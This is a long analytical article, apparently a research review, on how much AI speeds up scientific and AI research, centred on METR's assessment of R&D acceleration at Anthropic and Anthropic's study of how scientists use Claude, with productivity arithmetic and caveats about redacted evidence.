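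Able or well-supported scientists may also be the first to take up AI. To test this, Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had received similar numbers of citations in their first three years. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24.45% more citations a year. When the researchers matched scientists on their early papers instead of their citations, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers.

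The threefold difference shrinks to about 10% among scientists who started out alike, so most of the original gap probably reflects who uses AI and how the study defines a user, not what AI does for them. Hao and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to AI, though they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. Two scientists with the same early record can still differ in ambition, funding or the laboratory they join next. Even 10% may be too high, because the comparison group contains only people who never published with AI, which tends to exclude those who became prolific later. But some supposed non-users probably used AI without mentioning it, which would make the estimate too low.

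Papers that used AI had about 19% fewer authors, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. If each paper needs fewer people, that could be a real gain in research productivity. But a project that analyses existing data usually needs fewer people than one that collects its own, with or without AI.

The study's other main finding is that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used software to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field, and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups are working separately on the same popular problem.

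The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that all mention neural networks may also appear more similar partly because they share vocabulary. But the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, and AI use was more common on topics with plenty of data. Companies that use the same public data may likewise concentrate on the same problems. Each could then find more compounds while the industry as a whole gains less, because two companies that discover the same compound can't both patent it.

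## AI research at Anthropic, assessed from inside

Company-wide records are too coarse to show what researchers produce with a language model. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined one company, Anthropic, more closely. Anthropic's researchers use its models to build the next ones, and nearly all their experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for a furnace or a clinical trial. If AI speeds up research anywhere, it should do so at Anthropic, and a chemical company would probably gain less.

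METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

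Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that somebody can check. METR added that 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace would not surprise it. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits these qualifications and says only that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

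### Measuring the pace

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it stops being informative once models pass nearly all of them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model scores higher for passing hard tests than easy ones, so the index can rank models that never took the same tests. METR used Anthropic's version of the index, AECI.

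METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, so it could include models that the public has never seen. It then compared how steeply scores rose before and after October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the blogger dprkay redrew METR's graph and put the newer slope at about 29 points a year. METR estimates that the newer slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, so the earlier slope must have been about 15 points a year. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio.

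That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include, and it relies on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. That assumption matters because it determines how much a point on the scale is worth. If the hardest tasks were closer together in difficulty than AECI assumes, so that 29 points at the top of the scale were worth only 20 further down, the acceleration would be 1.3, not 1.9. The results of METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

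When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

A single jump in progress can also look like a steeper slope. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using by early 2026, was a large advance on earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. Newer internal models' scores don't fit that account. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite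 well. If so, some of the 1.9 reflects a one-off gain that Anthropic may not repeat.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Computing power is an obvious confound, because AI companies train each generation of models with more of it, and models trained with more computing power are usually better. However, steady growth can't explain an acceleration. If Anthropic tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025, this would have raised both slopes equally. Only faster growth would make the second slope steeper, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain what it found.

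This still leaves several possible explanations, including better training methods, more researchers and AI itself. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, which alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. The other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2, so Anthropic is moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI (2 / 1.2).

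The 80% is a subjective judgement. METR calls it substantially uncertain and says it has no decisive evidence about AI's role. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Readers therefore can't check the reasoning that any claim about AI's effect depends on.

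### Computing power for experiments

Anthropic also uses computing power to try out ideas before it trains a full model. This research compute could have grown faster even if training compute did not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research compute grew because of AI. When researchers can write experiments faster, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to run them.

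Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes the researchers three times as productive and the company triples its research compute, progress becomes 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the researchers' higher productivity accounts for 55% of this gain and the added compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI itself. The table combines both shares with several of METR's estimates of the pace.

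| Pace compared with before October 2025 | From AI alone, if its share is 80% | From AI alone, if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.13 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.18 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.44 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 1.88 times |

Tadepalli starts from Anthropic's incentives, which don't establish how much computing power it bought. Chips are expensive and scarce, and Anthropic also needs them for training and serving customers, so it may not have been able to expand its research compute that much. But it has had plenty of new money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI.

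The dispute is partly about what "without AI" means. If Anthropic bought the additional computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would not have bought that computing power, and the whole 80% is due to AI. But Anthropic had to pay for those chips, so its research productivity has risen less than its pace of research. The same applies to any additional researchers it hired.

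### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR's estimate, and their answers have risen quickly. In a 2025 survey, 132 engineers and researchers said AI made them about 50% more productive on average. Kwa notes that by March 2026 the median answer in a staff survey was a multiplier of 4. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the answers little weight.

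These gains are for a person's own work, so they should be larger than the gain for the whole company, which also depends on computing power. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough conversion from the individual gain to the company's if computing power for research stays the same.

| Staff answers | Reported gain in own work | Implied gain in the company's research |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, survey of 132 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
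| March 2026, survey median | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| October 2026, Slack polls | 12 times | 3.9 times |

The last figure is about twice METR's estimate for the whole acceleration, so either the formula gives labour too much weight or the staff exaggerate, and both are plausible. The three groups also answered different questions, so the rise from 1.5 to 12 is not a reliable trend.

Greenblatt doubted even the figure of 4. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explained that, taken literally, it would mean Anthropic would be as well off without AI if each technical employee could do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought this very unlikely. An engineer may well answer "4 times" when she means that AI has made her coding four times as fast.

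METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued from a survey of staff that its models were far from automating research (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence that had appeared since the report.

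### From eight times the code to two and a half times the research

Code output doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, acknowledges that the eightfold rise in its merged code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa tries to estimate by how much. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is

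research = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

Eight times the code with no change in anything else then gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the research.

Kwa finds that the estimated gain in research output hardly depends on how well more code can substitute for other work. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would move their time away from coding. To produce eight times the code, they would then need AI to have made coding at least 23 times as fast, and the hours this freed would still raise their research output 2.75-fold. If code can largely replace other work, researchers would spend most of their time on coding, and a roughly fivefold increase in coding speed would be enough to explain the eightfold increase in code. Their research output would then rise 2.9-fold.

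A bigger problem is that the new lines may be worth less than the old ones. In METR's first programming experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimates fall to around 2. Researchers may also be coding more because it has become fun, or spending time on "Cadillac tasks" that their projects hardly need. However, wordiness probably explains little of the rise since late 2025, because AI was already writing most of the code by then. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times.

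Kwa's central guess is a gain of about 2.5 times for each researcher, though others at METR disagree with him. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make the company's research about 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.8 implied by METR's later assessment. The agreement is mildly reassuring because one estimate starts from lines of code and the other from benchmark scores. But each also depends on a guess, one about how time and computing power matter and the other about AI's share.

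Anthropic also publishes results from a recurring internal test, described by Tom's Hardware, in which each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Like Google's improvement to one of Gemini's calculations, this is a gain on a single step.

### Just under two, or about two

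Anthropic's public estimates have been lower than its employees'. In April 2026 it said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident of this, partly because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

METR also read a private version of the August report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

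These measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when the automation of research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. If METR's guess is right and AI accounts for 1.8 of the 2, whether that meets the threshold is largely a matter of interpretation.

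In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could say where it had relied on redacted material but could not show that material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

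Readers of METR's assessment are in a much better position than readers of Toner-Rodgers's preprint were. The company is named, it confirms that METR had access, and a team with no stake in its sales has seen the data. But outsiders can't repeat the reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have guessed 50% instead of 80% from the same records.

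Anthropic's interests could bias its records in either direction. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But reporting a doubling also crosses a threshold in its own safety policy and invites regulation. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, which gives some protection against bias in either direction, but it could use only the evidence that Anthropic chose to provide.

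METR also had no control company, because every leading AI developer now uses AI in its research. METR could compare Anthropic only with its own past, so anything else that changed around October 2025 is a possible confound.

Finally, AECI measures progress on tasks with checkable answers, so it could miss a slowdown, or an even larger gain, on vaguer work such as deciding which experiment to run. It is also based on test scores, which are only loosely related to what customers will pay for.

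Anthropic has proposed publishing more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures for AI companies: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. The computing figures would help settle Tadepalli's objection if they separated experiments from training and covered several years. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company.

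### Alarm and doubt

Cotra considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, because doubling a company's overall progress takes a much larger increase in its researchers' labour. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If AI improves only the methods, they have to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, and she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Because each improvement is harder to find than the last, she thinks sustaining the faster pace may by now require about 10 times as much labour.

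She notes that this fits the 12 that staff reported on Slack. But the fit isn't strong evidence, since METR gave the 12 little weight and the 10 rests on the assumption that AI caused the entire doubling. If AI had raised the pace to only 1.5 times, the same steps would give a labour gain of about three to four times before allowing for harder ideas.

Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will compound, as better models speed up the work on still better ones. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and points out that METR saw no clear bottleneck to stop the acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so this conclusion too rests on METR's judgement.

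Comparable figures from other companies would make it easier to tell whether AI is responsible. OpenAI's records of its own researchers cover agents' hours and costs, and Google's AlphaEvolve results concern particular programs, so neither gives an overall pace of progress. The public version of Epoch's index does allow a comparison. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist uses it to make the best argument for doubt.

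According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning, a new training method that teaches models to reason through a problem before answering. Hardly anyone credits AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later.

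METR's assessment is partly compatible with this, since METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025. They disagree about why Anthropic was still improving so quickly in October 2026. In nostalgebraist's account, the method is enough to explain it, because OpenAI's scores also kept rising at the faster rate once the method was in place. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by then, but the evidence that might persuade a sceptic is redacted.

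Future scores could help show whether the change of pace came from a new training method or from AI doing most of the research. If a new method caused a one-time change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year, or more slowly as the method's benefits run out. If AI is doing most of the research, the scores should rise faster with each better model, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

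## Assisting researchers and replacing them

At Anthropic, AI speeds up research that people still direct. If AI doubles output by doing half of the work, doing the other half as well can raise output by far more than another doubling. A company gets that larger gain only if AI can do all of the work.

### The last few per cent

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of researchers' time, and AI takes over 50 of them instantly and for free. The researchers can now finish two projects in the time one used to take. If AI takes over a share s of the hours, output is multiplied by at most 1/(1 − s), as long as every project still needs the same mix of work. That limit is 10 for a share of 90% and 100 for 99%. At 100% the formula sets no limit, because projects no longer need researchers' time. Output then depends on what the AI costs and how long the experiments take.

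If a company expects AI to take over 35% of its research and the true figure is 30%, it will get slightly less output than it planned. If it expects 95% and the true figure is 90%, it will get half the output it planned.

Time spent checking the AI's work also reduces the gain in output. If AI takes over 90 of a chemist's 100 hours of work, and she spends five minutes checking each hour's worth, she needs 7.5 hours for checking and 10 for her own part. Her output then rises by a factor of 5.7, compared with 10 if she checked nothing.

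Mistakes accumulate if nobody checks an AI agent's work. Suppose a project has 20 steps, a mistake in any of them can ruin it, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. A researcher who corrects the occasional mistake will find this agent very useful, but if it works alone, it will get all 20 steps right in only 36% of projects. At 99% per step, that would rise to 82%. The researcher might barely notice the improvement, but it could determine whether the company still needs her on the project.

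### When one kind of work can't make up for another

The 1/(1 − s) rule assumes a fixed mix of work. Economists relax this assumption with a production function, which is a formula for how different inputs combine into output. Divide a chemist's job into two equal halves, analysing data and running experiments, and let a and b be how much of each she gets done compared with before. The constant-elasticity production function is

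output = (½·a^ρ + ½·b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. When σ is close to zero, another analysis is useless without another experiment, but when σ is very large, either can replace the other.

If AI makes her ten times as productive at analysis, a is 10 and b is still 1. When the halves substitute poorly, with σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1), or 1.8 times what it was. At σ = 1, the formula becomes a^½ × b^½, which gives 3.2 times. When the halves are perfect substitutes, the formula is the simple average of a and b, which gives 5.5 times.

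| Elasticity of substitution | Half the work ten times as productive, hours unchanged | Same, with hours moved to where they help most | All the work ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix) | 1 time | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |

The chemist can do better by changing how she spends her week. If the elasticity of substitution between analysis and experiments is 0.5, she should spend about a quarter of her time on analysis and the rest on experiments. If the two are perfect substitutes, she should give up experiments.

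When analysis and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, improving the AI used for analysis alone adds little. If AI made analysis a thousand times as productive instead of ten, with an elasticity of 0.5 and unchanged hours, output would rise only from 1.8 to 2.0 times its original level. If analysis and experiments both became ten times as productive, output would rise tenfold. A measured 1.8-fold gain from an assistant is therefore compatible with a very large gain from full automation, but it doesn't show that full automation is near.

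The elasticity also changes what the figures from Anthropic imply. Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of 1, which is why the 12-fold gain that staff reported on Slack seemed to imply much faster research than METR found. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the same gain implies research 2.0 times as fast, in line with METR's estimate. A lower elasticity could therefore explain the discrepancy, but so could staff exaggerating their gains.

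In Anthropic's trial, social scientists given Claude Code started 14% more projects but did not submit or post more papers, which may reflect a bottleneck. Liao and colleagues warn that, in science generally, speeding up some tasks may do little if other essential tasks stay slow.

### What scientists hand over to Claude

In *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), Anthropic's economics team applied this kind of reasoning to whole fields of research. They began with 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, including 128,914 from Claude's general-purpose interfaces and 78,135 from Claude Code. They also surveyed 528 scientists.

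To see which work people brought to Claude, the team used a database that *SciNET* (Althoff, 2026) describes as a science version of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of jobs and tasks. Althoff, one of the study's lead authors, built it with a language model. The database divides research into 7,262 tasks in 34 fields and estimates how many hours a year researchers spend on each. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a second language model then sorted the sessions, and the team kept only its labels to protect users' privacy.

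The sorting was rough. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. The broad pattern held when the team kept only the roughly 60% of sessions the model was most confident about.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
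| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The scientists in the survey ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as most important for research results, followed by gathering data, but Claude is used comparatively little for either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives several possible reasons. Gathering data is often physical work, and some scientists prefer to think of their own ideas or doubt that AI has good ones. Some brainstorming may also happen in sessions labeled as another task. OpenAI's logs suggest that scientists do share some of the work of developing ideas with AI. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask AI what to investigate when they are exploring a new direction, but usually supply the idea and ask AI to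 refine or evaluate it once they are developing a specific question.

Use also varies widely between fields. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounts for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. Chemistry and medicine have a smaller share of the sessions than of the researchers.

### From two times to sixteen

The team then estimated how much more research each field could produce on the same budget, which depends on how much of each task AI could do. The survey offered scientists five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, which the team treated as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the human hours. They matched these levels to tasks using a ranking of how capable AI is at each one. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), by this method AI could do between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new piece of research, with a median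 of 38%.

By the simple rule, those shares limit gains to between 1.4 and 2.1 times, with a median of 1.6. To account for the cost of AI, the team assumed a researcher costs $95 an hour, an agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to save the researcher one. Each hour saved therefore costs $6. A project that took 100 researcher hours cost $9,500. If AI takes over 38 of those hours, the project costs $5,890 for the researchers and $228 for the AI, so the same budget pays for 1.55 times as many projects.

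The team's own model is more elaborate, but its results for today's AI are close to this arithmetic.

| Field | Today's AI, if everyone used it | 75% of non-physical work handed to AI | All non-physical work handed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | About 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | Almost 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

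If AI did exactly three quarters of every task and the mix of work stayed the same, output could rise at most fourfold, but the middle column shows an almost eightfold rise. Either some tasks in the scenario must be more than 75% automated, or researchers must be able to shift towards work that AI has made faster.

The 16 in the last column is the ratio of two assumed prices, $95 for an hour of a researcher's work and $6 for the AI that replaces it, so it is hardly a finding about science. Halving the AI's price would double the gain to about 32. If the agent needed as long as the researcher, replacing the hour would cost $30 and the gain would be about three.

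Chemistry gains much less because 38–41% of the hours in laboratory fields go into physical work, which the scenarios leave to people. If people still do 40% of the hours and the mix of work stays fixed, output could reach 2.5 times its original level with free AI, or 2.3 times at Anthropic's prices. The study's figure of three to four times is higher, so its model seems to let additional analysis partly replace experiments. That is plausible up to a point, since a good simulation can save a chemist from testing a hopeless compound. The constant-elasticity function with an elasticity of 0.5 gives 3.3 times at the same prices.

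Automated laboratories could raise this limit, but the costs left out of the model could lower it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the simulations don't fully account for spending on equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses. If equipment and materials were half the cost of a chemistry project and didn't get cheaper, making the labour 3.5 times as productive would raise output only 1.6 times. For a computer science team that spends as much on computing as on salaries, making the labour 16 times as productive would raise output only 1.9 times, unless the team could use the extra labour to save computing power.

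### What Anthropic measured and what it assumed

The study measured how people use Claude, but it did not observe any increase in research output.

| Part of the estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which tasks people bring to Claude | Usage logs, sorted by a language model |
| How long researchers spend on each task | A language model's estimates, with checks against papers and laboratory protocols |
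| How capable AI is at each task | A ranking based on a language model's comparisons of pairs of tasks |
| Share of hours AI could take over | Scientists' answers, extended to other tasks with the ranking |
| Prices of AI and researchers | Assumed |
| Complete automation of non-physical work | Assumed |

Usage data give the capability ranking some support. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, appeared in Claude sessions about twice as often as their share of research time would suggest, and four times as often in Claude Code. People seldom used Claude for the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical tasks. But use is weak evidence that Claude does a task well, because researchers may discard its answers.

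The study also reports a correlation of 0.78 between AI's capability at a task and how well the task suits reinforcement learning, for example because a computer can check the answer quickly. It makes sense that AI companies can train models better on such tasks. But language models produced both sets of ratings, so some of the correlation may only reflect how language models rate AI's abilities, rather than the abilities themselves.

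The logs probably include few company researchers, because the sessions came from individual subscriptions and a large company would normally buy a business plan. Most of the 528 scientists were active AI users in the life and health sciences. About 40% expected AI to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, and 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it never would. These forecasts come from people who already like the tools, so they are only weak evidence for the 16-fold scenario.

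The estimates could be too low because the study leaves out work other than research, such as teaching and reviewing, which takes up 63.4% of researchers' time according to the task database. If AI saved a quarter of that time and researchers spent it on research, their research hours would rise by 43%, even if AI didn't help with any research task. Company scientists seldom teach, but they also have non-research work, such as meetings and paperwork.

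### A model with people in it

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a separate paper also called *AI in Science*, assume nearly the opposite of Anthropic's last scenario. They treat AI as a tool that helps scientists search huge numbers of combinations, and consider human judgement indispensable for guessing at explanations, understanding context and weighing trade-offs, especially where data are scarce.

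Their model divides research into stages, because AI helps more with some than with others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, helps greatly with design, while tools that generate questions help in subtler ways. The benefits also differ by field, for instance between biology, which has plenty of data, and physics, which has few anomalies to explain.

The model contains ordinary scientists and scientists who are expert in using AI. Improvements in AI raise productivity more when a larger share of the scientists are experts. Suppose AI makes ordinary chemists 1.2 times as productive and experts twice as productive, and a new version raises these figures to 1.3 and 4. A laboratory where 10% of the chemists are experts would go from 1.28 to 1.57 times its output without AI, while one where half are experts would go from 1.6 to 2.65 times. The second laboratory's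 gain is over three times as large, which is why Agrawal and his co-authors emphasise training and how a company organises its research.

This is an argument for assisting researchers well, but it can't settle whether AI will replace them, because the need for human judgement is an assumption of the model. If AI became good at judgement too, the laboratory with more AI experts might lose its advantage.

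### Novices and experts

Most experiments have compared people by their experience of the work, which is different from their skill with AI. On clearly defined tasks, less experienced people often gain more, as junior programmers did with GitHub's Copilot and product managers did with Figma's AI tool. At Procter & Gamble, experience made no clear difference. The claim that the best scientists gain most came from the preprint that MIT disowned.

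A likely explanation is that AI supplies a skill that the novice lacks and the expert already has. A manager who can't build a panel of comments benefits a lot when software can build it for her. But someone had already told her what to build, and deciding what to build is a large part of a researcher's job.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz found AI less helpful for judging which results mattered. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), a guest article for Anthropic, he describes how he stopped pressing Claude to work on his own problems and let it find ones that suited it. This led him to build BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for similar calculations in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but uninteresting, and Schwartz had to bring in specialists who knew which questions mattered in their fields.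 This is only one case, but it fits the model of Agrawal and his co-authors well. OpenAI's logs also show that scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater expertise, even within the same kind of task.

Agents may be enabling people without formal coding experience to direct complex technical work. Anthropic examined this possibility in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. Over the seven months to April 2026, the value of the typical task rose by about 25%, based on what clients offer freelancers for similar jobs. People were therefore giving the agent more demanding work, but the increase could come from better models, more skilful users or a change in who was using the tool. Freelance prices are also a poor guide to the value of research tasks that nobody would pay a freelancer to do.

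### Looking for replacement in headcounts

Earlier studies don't clearly show the fall in research jobs that one might expect if AI were replacing researchers. In the study by Babina and colleagues, companies that hired more AI specialists also grew faster in total employment, though that was before ChatGPT. Nine in ten executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on jobs. Even at Anthropic, one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for faster progress.

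None of these figures isolates researchers whose work AI could do, and headcount is a poor measure of replacement anyway. If AI halves the researchers' hours that a project needs, a company that runs the same number of projects needs half as many researchers. But projects now cost less, and if the company runs two and a half times as many, it needs 25% more researchers, even though AI has replaced them on half of the work. A company may also cut its research staff because a drug failed or investors lost patience. Counting people's hours per finished project over several years would be more informative.

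The AI papers that Hao and colleagues studied had fewer junior scientists, which may hint that AI is replacing them, though such projects may simply need fewer people. AI would plausibly take over beginners' tasks first, since these are often the best defined. If companies do hire fewer beginners, they could save money now but later run short of experts to direct the agents, because today's beginners would have become those experts.

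### Replacement one task at a time

There is better evidence that AI can replace people on single tasks. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude, given a contract laboratory's raw files and a two-sentence prompt, finished two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. Its results matched the laboratory's on hydrogen counts and on purity (96.4% against 96.33%). An analyst could trust these results because the laboratory had already done the same work, so the test saved no time. A company would save time only if it accepted such an analysis without repeating it.

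In biology and biomedicine, 73.3% of sessions with Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, had a high degree of AI autonomy, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. The average Claude Science session did work that would have taken a person an estimated 10.3 hours. These figures are based on a language model's judgements of the sessions, and the people who chose a specialised tool probably brought it different problems. Radar Digital notes that autonomy on a specific task doesn't show that the tool can run a whole project without supervision. In OpenAI's logs, scientists hardly ever asked ChatGPT to do that.

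Robots can do some of the physical work. At A-Lab they replaced chemists at the furnace, but chemists still had to check the X-ray patterns by hand to establish what had been made. This fits Anthropic's observation that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas such as mathematics, where checking an answer is relatively fast. Where checking is slower, generating hypotheses faster may only add to the backlog of untested ones.

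### Who discovered the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with discovering an enzyme system encoded by viruses that infect bacteria. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and they sit beside repeated stretches of DNA. Anthropic compared this arrangement to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knew what the new system did.

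Anthropic said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". If so, this would be one of the clearest cases of agents replacing researchers on a substantial piece of biology, though only in the search. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), people did all of the company's laboratory work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed Anthropic's account. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years and shared unpublished work with Claude, and he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists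 could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

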